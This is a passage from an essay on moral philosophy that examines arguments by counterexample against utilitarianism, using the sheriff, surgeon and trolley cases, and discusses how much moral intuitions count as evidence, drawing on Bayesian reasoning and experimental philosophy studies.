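Many utilitarians deny that people should calculate sums of well-being in daily life. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles learned in childhood, such as "do not kill the innocent". At the critical level, they work out which principles to teach and what to do when principles conflict. A being with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, whom Hare calls the archangel, would need only critical thinking. The rest of us are short of time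 and inclined to bias our calculations in our own favour, so we usually do better by keeping to the principles.

Hare objected to testing moral principles against far-fetched cases. Suppose that seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 percent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 percent. It would be foolish to stop wearing them because of the 5 percent, and Hare thought many philosophers argue just as badly when they reject a moral principle because of a merely conceivable case.

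This is a good defence of a principle that parents teach their children, but it does not protect a claim about what makes acts right. Premise 1 is about every act, so it is like the claim that a seat belt reduces the risk in *every* collision, which the 5 percent would refute. Hare himself held that the right act is the one the archangel would choose. If the facts are as McCloskey describes them, the archangel would have the innocent man hanged. Knutsson (2017) makes the same point about any view that combines a utilitarian standard of rightness with non-utilitarian habits. However good the habits are, an act is still right if it has the best results. The best habits may also differ between people, and a president might do the most good by being prepared to kill when enough is at stake.

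The distinction between levels counts more heavily against premise 4. Hare imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage. He is sure that he ought to lie to the guards, but he feels guilty when he does, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. By the same reasoning, decent people would feel repugnance at the sheriff's act even if it were right. Smart adds that we would dislike and fear a man who could bring himself to do it, because someone so tough might do terrible things when tempted to act wrongly.

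The comparison is limited because in Berlin Hare feels guilty about an act that he judges right, whereas most people who recoil from the sheriff's act also judge it wrong after thinking it over. Hare would disregard that judgment, because he allows critical thinking to use only facts and the logic of moral words. Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, replies that Hare's own utilitarianism rests on a moral intuition.

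### Neighbouring versions of the theory

An objection to classical utilitarianism may not apply to a similar theory. The surgeon argument, for instance, applies to negative utilitarianism only if premise 2 also specifies how much the six people would suffer. A defender can therefore try to avoid the objection by switching to a similar theory, and the critic has to check whether the objection still applies.

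Rule-utilitarians judge an act by whether it conforms to the most useful rules, and those rules presumably forbid sheriffs to frame people. McCloskey answered that an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one, and rule-utilitarians would then have to approve of the whole system. Smart agreed, and did not think utilitarians could avoid such implications by adopting rule-utilitarianism.

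Other consequentialists count a killing as a worse outcome than a death that someone fails to prevent, so on their view killing the visitor may not produce the best outcome. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that this abandons what made consequentialism compelling, a view of action that puts killing and letting die on a par. The amended theory may well avoid the counterexample, but it needs a new argument for it.

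On one compromise theory of punishment, legislators aim at good consequences while judges punish only people who deserve it, so a judge who followed the theory could not frame an innocent man. Byas, in *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob*, argues that critics can construct other cases that raise the same problem. A theory can thus avoid the specific implication an objection describes and still face the underlying problem, but the critic has to describe the new case and show that the theory gives the counterintuitive verdict there too.

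### Whether readers judge the case as described

Even when step 3 follows, readers may reject it because they picture a more ordinary case. In *Counterexamples to Consequentialism*, Chappell (2012) suspects that readers do this with the surgeon case. Killing patients for their organs is nearly always disastrous, and a surgeon who expected to be the exception would almost certainly be reckless, so consequentialists can condemn that surgeon too. If the voice of God had assured the surgeon that the killing would save lives overall and have no unintended effects, Chappell would endorse it, though he still finds it "a bitter pill to swallow". In a 2014 post, *Objections to Consequentialism*, he adds that merely stipulating a good outcome predictably fails to remove our aversion to such irresponsible behaviour.

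Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, separates two explanations of why attacking someone seems worse than harming them as a side effect. The acts themselves may differ morally, or people may be responding to the very different chances of harm and good that the two kinds of act have in real life. A critic of utilitarianism needs the first explanation to be correct, and must make sure that readers imagine the chances as equal, as well as stating in the case that they are.

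Julian Savulescu tried to remove the distractions from the surgeon case. In his version, which Chappell discusses in *Savulescu's Epidemic* (2013), an epidemic leaves people unconscious, and only one in six will recover. Doctors can identify a patient whose antibodies would save five others, but extracting them would kill that patient. Chappell finds it intuitively right to extract them. But besides making the case more realistic, Savulescu asks which policy people would prefer in advance, and extracting the antibodies raises everyone's chance of survival from one in six to five in six. The visitor in Thomson's case gains nothing from the surgeon's plan. Someone who approves of the extraction but condemns the surgeon may therefore be responding to that difference, without being confused about the facts.

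Eduardo Rivera-López tried to help the critics by building a counterexample that relies only on normal causes and effects. He starts from inconclusive evidence that each execution saves 18 lives by deterring murders. He supposes that this is true and widely known, and that Tom murders someone in order to be executed. If we count only deaths, and *p* is Tom's chance of execution, he can expect to save 18*p* lives and cause 1 + *p* deaths. The murder does more good than harm if *p* is greater than 1/17, or about 6 percent. Chappell accepts that such a murder could be worthwhile, but doubts that it would be the best thing Tom could do. He adds that Tom would show a malicious character if he preferred murder to an equally effective way of helping people. A commenter on Chappell's post objected that few readers believe a murder could save 18 lives, even while considering the case. Chappell agreed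 that what matters is how plausible readers find the stipulation, not how similar the imagined world is to ours.

Readers can follow some unlikely stipulations, such as that the trolley in the switch case will certainly kill five people unless someone diverts it. Most philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favoured diverting it. So a utilitarian can't dismiss every verdict about an artificial case as a failure of imagination. But guaranteed secrecy may be harder to accept than a working switch, because it conflicts with what readers know about hospitals. One check is to ask people why they object to the killing. If they mention the danger of discovery, they have not taken in premise 2. If they say that the visitor has a right not to be killed, their objection does not depend on the danger, although the reasons people give are not always their real ones.

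### Whether unlikely cases count for less

Timothy Sprigge replied to McCloskey in 1965 that such killings are unlikely to be the best option in real life, and that the examples have much less force because they are fanciful. He also expected some conflict with ordinary moral opinion, since a theory that never disagreed with it could not be used to criticize it. Hare complained about examples in which the sheriff "knows – do not ask me how" that nobody will ever learn of the man's innocence. He thought our intuitions are sound because they guide us acceptably in common cases, so we should not be surprised if they conflict with utilitarianism in uncommon ones. McCloskey replied that the case is logically possible, which is all the critic needs.

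Smart granted this. He objected only to McCloskey's remark that he was "happy" to accept the implication. He hoped that no sheriff would ever face such a choice, but he thought a consistent utilitarian must accept the implication. He also pointed out that the opposite verdict is hard to accept, since it would mean letting hundreds of people die painfully.

McCloskey and Smart are right about the logic, but Hare and Sprigge can still question our grounds for premise 4, because a judgment about a very strange case may be unreliable. It is reasonable to discount a judgment to the extent that readers have to set aside what they know about the world to make it, but not simply because the case is unlikely. Gettier's story about the ten coins is extremely improbable, yet readers know what it is to be right by luck and can judge the story without suspending any of their ordinary beliefs. They have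 to set aside much more to accept that the sheriff is certain about the future.

A philosopher who discounts objections to their own theory must apply the same discount to objections against rival theories. Knutsson suggests that someone who wants to avoid unrealistic counterexamples to their own morality should use realistic ones against other people's. A utilitarian who dismisses the sheriff case as unrealistic therefore cannot rely on a case in which killing one person would save a million as an objection to a rival theory.

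Strange cases also have uses that do not depend on the verdict. Bernard Williams, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, describes a man who can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, who would otherwise die with them. Hare remarks that even Williams seems to think shooting might be right. But Williams wanted readers to ask whether they accept utilitarianism's way of looking at the question, as well as its answers. Someone might agree that the man should shoot and still think utilitarianism gives the wrong reason.

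### The assumption that judgments about cases are a good guide

A critic might get all of this right and still not have refuted the theory conclusively. Mizrahi (2015), in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, argues that counterexamples refute only a conjunction. Let *T* be the theory and *A* the assumption that judgments about hypothetical cases are a good method for finding out the truth about their subject. Let *J* be the judgment people would make about the case if *T* and *A* were both true. The argument is then:

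(*T* and *A*) → *J*

not-*J*

So not-*T* or not-*A*

In the surgeon case, *J* is the judgment that killing the visitor is right. Most people do not make that judgment, so either utilitarianism is false or our judgments about such cases are unreliable.

Mizrahi compares philosophers' use of counterexamples to an early argument against Copernicus. Critics argued that if the Earth moved around the Sun, the nearer stars would appear to shift during the year, and nobody could see such a shift. They had wrongly assumed that the stars were close enough for the shift to be visible to the naked eye. Astronomers later used the moons of Jupiter as evidence against Ptolemy's system, but only after Galileo had convinced them that telescopes could be trusted. Mizrahi thinks that philosophers who rely on counterexamples must likewise show that their method is reliable, and that they have not done so.

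His argument does less damage than it may appear to, because the five-step argument against utilitarianism does not use *A*. If premise 4 is true, the theory is false, however unreliable our judgments are in general. The critic needs *A*, or something like it, as a reason to *believe* premise 4. Even then, *A* is stronger than necessary, since a judgment about one case can be trustworthy when judgments about many others are not. A critic could also support premise 4 with an argument, for instance from a right not to be killed, although the premises of that argument would need support too.

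To the reply that intuition is the best method we have, Mizrahi answers that the best available method may still be a bad one. He also observes that physicists accept quantum mechanics even though it is counterintuitive. But physicists have experiments that support quantum mechanics, and utilitarians have nothing comparable. A utilitarian who discards judgments about cases must find other support for the theory, such as the conviction that everyone's well-being matters equally, and then explain why that conviction is more trustworthy than the discarded judgments. Mizrahi has good grounds for denying that a counterexample alone conclusively refutes a theory, but it can still be strong evidence against the theory if the judgment behind it is reliable.

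Pourghannad and Hosseini, in *The Counterexample Method and Armchair Philosophy*, point out another assumption, that the key word means the same thing in the theory and in the judgment. One of Chappell's readers asked whether consequentialism makes it morally wrong to eat a slice of cake that will slightly reduce one's own happiness. Chappell replied that he takes the theory to be about what one ought to do all things considered, not about wronging others. If "wrong" in premise 4 means only "what a decent person would refuse to do", the premise may be true without contradicting step 3.

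Pourghannad and Hosseini also argue that counterexamples are useless even when the meaning is the same, because anyone who fully possessed a concept could see that a proposed analysis of it was false without needing a case. By that standard, hardly anyone could claim to possess the concept of knowledge. Counterexamples help because people can often recognize instances of something they cannot define.

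### What a referee can look for

A referee can suspect that an argument to absurdity is badly built if:

- The author states the verdict without deriving it, or compares two options when the agent plainly has others.
- The author adds facts in reply to objections, but relies on the reaction that readers had to the original story.
- The complaint is about the agent's character or way of deliberating, while the theory concerns only which acts are right.
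- Words such as "wrong" or "knows" change meaning between the theory and the judgment about the case.
- The author derives the verdict from one version of a theory and announces the refutation of the whole family.
- The test case differs from its comparison case in several ways, and the author credits the change in verdict to only one of them.
- The author dismisses unrealistic cases as a test of their own theory but uses them against its rivals.
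- The only support for premise 4 is a word like "clearly", and the author treats the result as a proof.

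## Deciding how much an intuition counts as evidence

Once a critic has shown that utilitarianism implies the verdict, the argument depends on premise 4, that it is not right for the surgeon to kill the visitor. Few critics argue for this premise. Most rely on the fact that the killing seems wrong, and philosophers disagree about what kind of evidence that gives them and how strong it is.

### What the evidence is

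George Bealer and Michael Huemer treat the fact that a claim seems true as evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) illustrates this with Bealer's example of de Morgan's laws, one of which is that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "not A or not B". Such a law often seems neither true nor false at first, but after a moment's reflection it just seems true. Huemer holds that whenever something seems true to a person, they have some justification for believing it, though other evidence can override this. On his view, a person to whom the killing seems wrong has a reason to reject utilitarianism, even if they cannot defend premise 4. A utilitarian to whom it seems wrong has the same reason, and needs stronger reasons to keep the theory.

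What seems true can be false, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people who have measured them. Shelly Kagan suggested that some moral intuitions may be similar illusions. Bealer and Huemer can accept this, but they would expect a person to have independent evidence against an intuition, such as measuring provides for the lines, before disregarding it.

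Timothy Williamson says he is aware of no such state in himself, only of a conscious inclination to believe. He also thinks philosophers are wrong to treat facts about their own minds as their evidence. On his view, the critic's evidence is *that the killing is wrong*, provided the critic knows this. This evidence contradicts utilitarianism and so refutes it. But a critic who merely thinks they know the killing is wrong lacks this evidence, and may be unable to tell that they lack it. Utilitarians will say that every critic merely thinks they know it.

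Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch deny that philosophers rely on intuitions. In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, Cappelen reports that he searched well-known thought experiments for judgments with the features usually attributed to intuitions, such as justifying other claims without needing justification, and found none. He thinks that verdicts about cases rest on what readers already know, often with a little argument added. For example, Saul Kripke describes a man who knows only that Richard Feynman is a physicist but can still use the name "Feynman" to refer to him. Readers accept this because they know a lot about how people use names, although they would struggle to explain their reasoning. According to *Abduction by Philosophers* (Andow 2016), Deutsch thinks we should ask whether a case is a counterexample, not whether it is an intuitive one.

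If Cappelen and Deutsch are right, someone who finds the surgeon case compelling should ask themselves why. If the answer is that the visitor has a right not to be killed, the objection to utilitarianism is as strong as the case for that right. If they can give no answer, they may still know that the killing is wrong, but they have little to offer a utilitarian who denies it. Cappelen also considers explaining intuitions away a waste of time, and a utilitarian who agreed would answer the critic's reasons instead.

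Climenhaga (2018), in *Intuitions are Used as Evidence in Philosophy*, replies that this does not fit what philosophers do. They tend to believe what they find intuitive, and when they don't, they often try to explain why it seems true. *Is it right to use intuition as evidence?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) applies the point to the utilitarian reply that people confuse a killing like the surgeon's with more harmful ones. Utilitarians would not need this reply unless the intuition counted against their theory. Cappelen can answer that the practice is a mistake, so Climenhaga's observations are better evidence of how philosophers reason than of how they should reason.

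The positions differ less than they seem to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a seeming can justify a person in believing a claim, and the claim can then serve as a premise. The surgeon argument fits this account, since its premise 4 is about the surgeon and not about anyone's mind. Andow likewise finds that none of the critics of intuition denies that our ordinary ways of thinking about cases supply much of our evidence. Two people who disagree about premise 4 can also usefully start from the seeming, since both can agree that it occurs.

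### Giving priority to verdicts about cases

Frances Kamm gives priority to verdicts about cases over principles. She typically works through many slightly different cases, looks for a principle that fits all her verdicts, and then asks whether the principle expresses some idea that matters morally. For example, she used her case of the driver and the button against one of Thomson's principles. Someone who works this way and finds a counterexample compelling will keep the verdict and give up or amend the theory, however simple and attractive it is.

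A principle may seem true only because the cases that refute it have not come to mind. This is a good reason to be more suspicious of principles than of verdicts about single cases, since a principle covers countless cases that nobody has considered. But verdicts can respond to features that do not matter. Weatherson cites Peter Unger's observation that people judge cases differently when the cases differ only in how conspicuous the suffering is. Someone who kept all these verdicts would have to say that conspicuousness matters morally.

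Weatherson treats counterexamples as one of four considerations in judging a theory, along with whether it has unacceptable theoretical consequences, whether its concepts are theoretically significant, and whether it is simple. Weak intuitions count for less than strong ones, and some philosophers treat very obscure cases as "spoils to the victor", to be decided by whichever theory does best elsewhere.

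### Whether anyone can test intuitions

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, argues that the method seems authoritative because it resembles science, where researchers also adjust theories to fit observations and dismiss some observations as noise. But scientists can test their instruments. When Galileo's opponents asked whether his telescope had produced the mountains he saw on the moon, the proper response was to point it at objects of known size, shape and distance.

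Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* sets out what Cummins requires of a similar test for intuitions. The test must give access to the same subject matter without relying on intuitions or on any other source that needs testing. It also cannot consist of cases on which everyone already agrees. To test intuitions about killing, we would need an independent way to find out which killings are right. Cummins thinks that only a fully worked-out theory could provide this, and that anyone who had such a theory could do without intuitions. He concludes that intuition is useless, because "it can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

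Ernest Sosa replied that perception as a whole cannot be independently tested either. We can test a telescope with our eyes, but we cannot test all our senses without using any of them. If perception is still useful, the lack of an independent test does not make intuition useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that if we could trust a source only after another source had confirmed its reliability, we would need an endless series of sources, and nobody would be justified in believing anything. David Sosa (2006), in *Scepticism about intuition*, also doubts that it is more reasonable to be sceptical about intuition than about our other faculties.

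Weatherson thinks intuition still differs from perception, because we can use sight, touch and the other senses to check one another, but it is hard to see how to divide intuitions into kinds that could do the same. Irikefe answers that touch has not passed Cummins's test either, so checking sight by touch is like checking a platinum thermometer against an untested mercury one. He is right that this would not satisfy Cummins. But two thermometers that work in different ways would seldom show the same wrong temperature, so their agreement is good evidence that both are accurate. Intuitions about cases and intuitions about principles might check each other in the same way. In the dispute over utilitarianism, however, they conflict, and even their agreement would be weak evidence if people had acquired both from the same upbringing.

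Cummins also demands more of intuitions than anyone could have demanded of the telescope. Edouard Machery, quoted by Irikefe, points out that Galileo could test the telescope on towers but not on the mountains of the moon. A partial test may be enough if the instrument passes and we understand it well enough to expect correct answers in the rest of its range. In *Intuition & Calibration* (2012), Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues found no good way to test intuitions even partially, but thought that philosophers might develop one.

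Irikefe is more hopeful. He would start from everyday judgments, such as the judgment that an act is cruel, and he argues that people judge philosophical cases with the same ability. In *Centrality and Marginalisation*, Weatherson (2014) similarly compares intuitions to an expert's quick recognition of a situation. He cites a fire commander who ordered his crew out of a burning house just before the floor collapsed. The commander realized only afterwards that the fire had been unusually quiet and his ears unusually hot.

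Such a skill is most trustworthy in situations like those where people acquired it. If the commander imagined the same quiet, hot room with a floor that could not collapse, he might still feel that he had to leave. Similarly, readers who have learned to recognize murder may still condemn the surgeon, even though the story removes many of the usual harms. Everyday cases cannot settle this dispute either, because utilitarians and their critics agree about almost all of them.

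Intuitions might also be reliable because people who have mastered a concept know how to apply it. Eklund, in *Intuitions, Conceptual Engineering, and Conceptual Fixed Points*, thinks this explanation works for some intuitions but not for the footbridge verdict. If a liquid on another planet looked like water but had a different chemical composition, we would say it was not water. If another community consistently said it was, we would conclude that they meant something slightly different by "water", and both communities could be right. But if they said that pushing the man was not wrong, we would think they disagreed with us about the same question, so mastering the word "wrong" does not guarantee that either side is correct. Eklund finds Gettier cases harder to classify, because calling a belief knowledge is partly an evaluation.

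### A calculation with invented numbers

Cummins's objection leaves open how accurate intuitions are, but it does not show that they are worthless. Climenhaga's *When are intuitions a good guide to reality?* uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence, to work out how much a particular intuition should change a person's mind. That depends mainly on how much more likely the person is to have the intuition if it is true than if it is false. By the same rule, an intuition supports a rival over a theory only to the extent that the person is more likely to have it if the rival is true than if the theory is true.

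All the numbers in the following example are invented. Let *T* be classical utilitarianism and *R* a rival that forbids every killing of an innocent person, and assume for now that exactly one of them is true. Before considering the footbridge case, a person gives *T* a probability of 0.6 and *R* a probability of 0.4. Let *I* be the fact that pushing the man seems wrong to them. They think that *I* has a probability of 0.5 if *T* is true, since people might well recoil from the push even if it were right, and 0.95 if *R* is true. The new probability of *T* is then

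P(*T* given *I*) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.30 / 0.68 ≈ 0.44

The person should now think *R* more likely than *T*, but *T* is far from refuted. The size of the change depends on the ratio of 0.95 to 0.5, not on how vividly the push seems wrong. If the push would seem just as wrong whichever theory were true, the intuition would not favor either theory.

The assumption that one of the two theories is true matters less than it may seem. The odds of *T* to *R* fall from 3:2 to 15:19, and they would change in the same way if the person also thought it quite likely that both theories were false.

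A philosopher who treats the verdict as decisive must think that the push would hardly ever seem wrong if it were right. If the probability of *I* given *T* were only 0.01, the probability of *T* would fall below 0.02. Assigning *I* such a low probability given *T* needs a defence, because people have found many right acts repugnant.

On the same numbers, anyone to whom the push does *not* seem wrong should raise their probability for *T* from 0.6 to 0.94, because that reaction has a probability of 0.5 under *T* and only 0.05 under *R*. A critic who finds that result absurd should reconsider the assumption that the push would seem wrong with a probability of 0.95 under *R*.

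A debunking explanation works by raising the probability of the intuition under the theory it threatens. Climenhaga's example is William Lane Craig's argument that there cannot be an actual infinity of things, because an infinite hotel could lose a guest and still have the same number of guests. Critics reply that we have experience only of finite collections, so such a hotel would seem impossible to us even if it were possible. Suppose that a utilitarian finds an equally good explanation of the footbridge intuition, and that the probability of *I* under *T* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Then

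P(*T* given *I*) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.54 / 0.92 ≈ 0.59

The intuition now makes almost no difference. Someone who thinks the explanation is only 50 percent likely to be right can use the average of 0.5 and 0.9, which is 0.7, and the probability of *T* then falls to about 0.53. A merely possible explanation therefore helps the utilitarian a little, but much less than a well-supported one.

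Now return to the first calculation, in which nobody has explained the intuition away, and add an intuition against the rival. *R* forbids killing one innocent person to save a million, and suppose that it seems to the person that this killing would be right. They give this second intuition a probability of 0.95 under *T* and 0.3 under *R*. Starting from the products in the first calculation,

P(*T* given both intuitions) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.3) = 0.285 / 0.399 ≈ 0.71

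The person ends up more confident in utilitarianism than they started, even though the footbridge intuition still counts against it just as much. Anyone who stopped after the first intuition would have favoured the theory that their evidence as a whole supports less, so critics also need to examine the rival theories.

### Whether moral theories can have such probabilities

Many philosophers think that basic moral principles, if true, could not have been false. If utilitarianism is necessarily true in this sense, *R* describes something impossible, and it is unclear what it means to ask how the push would seem if *R* were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard account treats every claim about what would follow from an impossibility as trivially true. On that account, if the push could not have been wrong, "if it were wrong, it would seem wrong" and "if it were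 wrong, it would seem right" are both true, and we learn nothing about our intuitions from either.

This is less of a problem if the probabilities measure a person's confidence. A person who is unsure of the product of two large numbers should become more confident of an answer when a calculator displays it, even though the product could not have been different. However, calculators have a good record of giving correct answers, and nobody can point to a similar record for intuitions about trolleys. Cummins's objection is therefore still a reason to doubt the 0.5 and the 0.95.

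Gilbert Harman's argument suggests that these two numbers should be equal. He claimed that we must assume physical facts to explain the observations that support a scientific theory, but need no moral facts to explain why killing the visitor seems wrong. If this means that the intuition is equally likely whichever moral theory is true, *T* stays at 0.6. Nicholas Sturgeon replied that an act's moral status could have been different only if the act had also differed in some non-moral way, and that we would then often have judged it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this reply helps with hypothetical cases, but finds another fault in Harman's argument. The argument seems to assume that, apart from claims about our own minds, we are justified in believing only what helps to explain our experiences and intuitions. That assumption does not help to explain them,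 so by its own standard we are not justified in believing it.

Utilitarians would gain little from Harman's argument anyway. It applies just as much to the intuition that everyone's well-being matters equally, and that intuition may be why the person gave *T* a probability of 0.6. The 0.6 may also already reflect the footbridge case. Someone who has known about the case for years has probably lowered their confidence in utilitarianism because of it, and would count the same intuition twice if they applied the calculation to their present opinion.

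### Whether similar cases are independent evidence

According to Climenhaga's 2018 article, philosophers reject a theory more confidently when it faces several counterexamples involving diverse cases. Diversity matters because a second intuition is weaker evidence if people who have the first are likely to have it whichever theory is true. Suppose the person in the first calculation also thinks it wrong for the surgeon to kill the visitor. If this intuition were independent of the footbridge intuition, with the same probabilities of 0.5 under *T* and 0.95 under *R*, the probability of *T* would fall from 0.44 to 0.29. But people who object to the push will usually object to the surgeon as well, whichever theory is true. If the probability that someone with the footbridge intuition also has the surgeon intuition is 0.9 under *T* and 0.98 under *R*, the probability of *T* falls only to 0.42.

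Two cases are more nearly independent if no single mistake would explain both intuitions. The surgeon and sheriff cases differ in many details, but in both, readers may be thinking of the harm such killings do in real life. An objection to utilitarianism that involves no killing, such as one about breaking a promise to a dying friend, would add more evidence than another story about killing one person to save five.

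Consulting more people does not necessarily help either. Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, imagines a device that distinguishes acids from bases and is right only 51 percent of the time. If its errors are random and each reading is independent, the majority answer becomes more reliable as the same sample is retested, reaching 95 percent after about 6,800 readings. Another device is right 95 percent of the time but always gives the same answer about the same sample, so repeating the test is pointless. Similarly, if a shared bias makes the push seem wrong to nearly everyone, asking another thousand people adds little evidence that it is wrong.

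Even reliable readings may not identify the true theory. Weinberg imagines 15 samples and 32,768 theories, one for each possible combination of acids and bases, all equally probable at the start. The 95 percent device identifies every sample as an acid. Only one theory predicted this, yet its probability is just 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 percent. With five samples, the theory that fitted every reading would have a probability of 77 percent. These percentages do not apply to ethics, because moral philosophers compare far fewer theories and find some more plausible than others. But someone who trusts each of their moral verdicts should still expect a few to be false, and if any are, a theory that fits them all is false too.

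In practice, every theory conflicts with some intuitive verdicts. Weinberg complains that philosophers have no agreed rules for deciding which conflicts are worse. He is not sure that any philosopher has ever admitted that the other side had the better overall trade-off.

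## Checking whether an intuition can be trusted

The footbridge intuition counted against utilitarianism in the calculation with invented numbers because the person thought they were much more likely to have it if the push was wrong than if it was right. Nobody can measure those probabilities directly, but experiments can show whether an intuition depends on morally irrelevant factors. A philosopher who wants to rely on an intuition can check whether it stays the same when the cases are reordered or reworded, whether other people share it, and whether training makes it more stable. They can then ask whether the best explanation of why people have the intuition makes it likely to be true.

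### Changes of order and wording

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported how 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees judged two trolley cases. Everyone rated the switch case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), where 4 meant neither. Half also rated Push, in which someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the path of a runaway boxcar. The other half rated Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops the victim through a trapdoor. Participants saw the two cases in random order.

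People who saw the switch case first rated it 3.2 on average, or slightly good, while those who saw it second rated it 4.2, or slightly bad. The average rating for the push case changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Of the people who saw the switch case first, 24 percent gave both cases the same rating, compared with 45 percent of those who saw it second. Most people who had just condemned the push apparently kept that verdict and judged the switch more harshly to match.

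This casts more doubt on the switch verdict than on the footbridge verdict. The argument against utilitarianism depends only on the judgment that pushing is wrong, and on average people thought the push was bad whichever order they saw the cases in. But critics also rely on the less stable switch verdict when they contrast the two cases, and Thomson's 1985 argument about killing and letting die depended on it.

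In a test of the effect of wording, the same respondents chose between two programmes for responding to a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. A second version described the same programmes by the number of people who would die. A similar pair of descriptions concerned a nuclear accident. Among the non-philosophers, 43 percent preferred the gamble when the first description they read gave the number of people saved, and 83 percent when it gave the number of deaths. Both programmes save 200 lives on average, so a theory that cares only about the expected number of survivors is indifferent between them. Depending on the wording, a critic of that theory could object that the certain programme seems better or that the gamble does.

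The psychologist David Mandel suggests that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, in which case their choices may be reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have the same effect whenever people read it. But choices moved closer to an even split when people had just answered a similar question in the opposite wording.

Other reported influences have turned out not to exist. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, reviews the evidence on Truetemp, a man with a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. He knows nothing about the device. In 2008, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg reported that people were more willing to say Truetemp knows the temperature if they had just read about someone who clearly lacked knowledge. Ziółkowski repeated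 the experiment three times and found no such effect.

Knobe describes a similar pattern in research on disgust. Researchers had asked people to judge moral cases while sitting in filthy rooms or listening to someone vomit, and several reported that disgust made the judgments harsher. When Landy and Goodwin combined 51 such studies, with 5,102 participants, they found an average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One study of 57 people had found a very large effect from a bitter drink, but a replication with 1,137 people found none. It is therefore a mistake to assume that any passing influence changes moral intuitions, though the effect of order on the switch case has held up in repeated tests.

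Knobe distinguishes instability from inconsistency. Intuitions are unstable if people answer the same question differently in different surroundings or groups. They are inconsistent if people's answers to different questions cannot all be true. The Experimental Philosophy Blog gives the example of two people who behave in exactly the same way, though only one causes harm. Many of us think that the one who causes harm deserves a lot of blame, that the other deserves little, and that a difference in outcome alone cannot affect how much blame a person deserves. All three intuitions may be stable, but at least one is false.

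### Whether other people share the intuition

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, gave American undergraduates a Gettier case. Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that thieves have stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Of the 66 students with a Western background, 74 percent gave the answer most philosophers would give, that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car. Only 43 percent of the 23 students with an East Asian background and 39 percent of the 23 with a background in the Indian subcontinent agreed. If these figures were right, epistemologists might have rejected the traditional analysis of knowledge because of an intuition peculiar to their own culture.

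The groups were small, and Knobe cites four later papers by three research teams that found no such cultural difference. He also cites a study by Adleberg and colleagues of fourteen cases in which philosophers had suspected a difference between men and women. The study found a difference in only one. When people disagree about a case, opinion often divides in a similar way around the world. In a large international study of whether someone could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything, 47 percent said yes and 53 percent said no, with no significant difference between world regions.

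Some intuitions do differ between cultures. Most philosophers think the name "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel even if all we believed about him was that he proved a certain theorem, and someone else had actually proved it. When Knobe pooled the studies of this and similar cases, 56 percent of Western responses and 45 percent of Asian responses agreed with most philosophers. A philosopher who uses such a case against a theory of names should worry about the difference between cultures, but has more reason to worry about the disagreement within each culture.

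Stich and Machery (2023) argue in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* that Knobe's account is seriously mistaken and rests on a misleading picture of the research. Knobe replies in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that even the studies they cite show surprising agreement between groups alongside the differences. They disagree partly about how large a difference must be to matter. In a large enough sample, a gap of a few percentage points is statistically significant, but it would hardly affect an argument based on a case if four in five people in every group judge that case the same way.

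How far these results can be trusted also depends on how well experiments in this field replicate. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova et al., 2018) reports that 20 research teams in eight countries repeated 40 studies from 2003 to 2015, and about 70 percent of the replications succeeded. Knobe adds that experiments that alter the text of a case have mostly replicated, while almost none of those that alter the participants' surroundings have. Readers should therefore look for a replication with a large sample before discounting a moral judgment because of a reported odd influence on it.

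A widely shared first reaction can also weaken on reflection. *Population Ethical Intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how people compare populations. Participants cared about both total and average welfare. They even thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than everyone else, because this raised the average. When prompted to reflect, they more strongly preferred the population with the better total. Classical utilitarianism forbids adding the suffering people, so a critic who used the first reaction against it would be relying on an intuition that many people start to abandon once they think about it.

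In the same experiments, participants thought that a population needs more than a bare majority of happy people to be good overall. Classical utilitarianism requires only a bare majority if the happiness and suffering are equally intense. But participants also thought that enough happy people could outweigh the unhappy ones, and that it is good to create new happy people. Negative utilitarianism conflicts with both judgments because it gives happiness no weight. A classical utilitarian might suspect that participants were imagining severe suffering and mild contentment, but would have to show that people accept a bare majority when they really hold the intensities equal.

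### Whether expertise protects it

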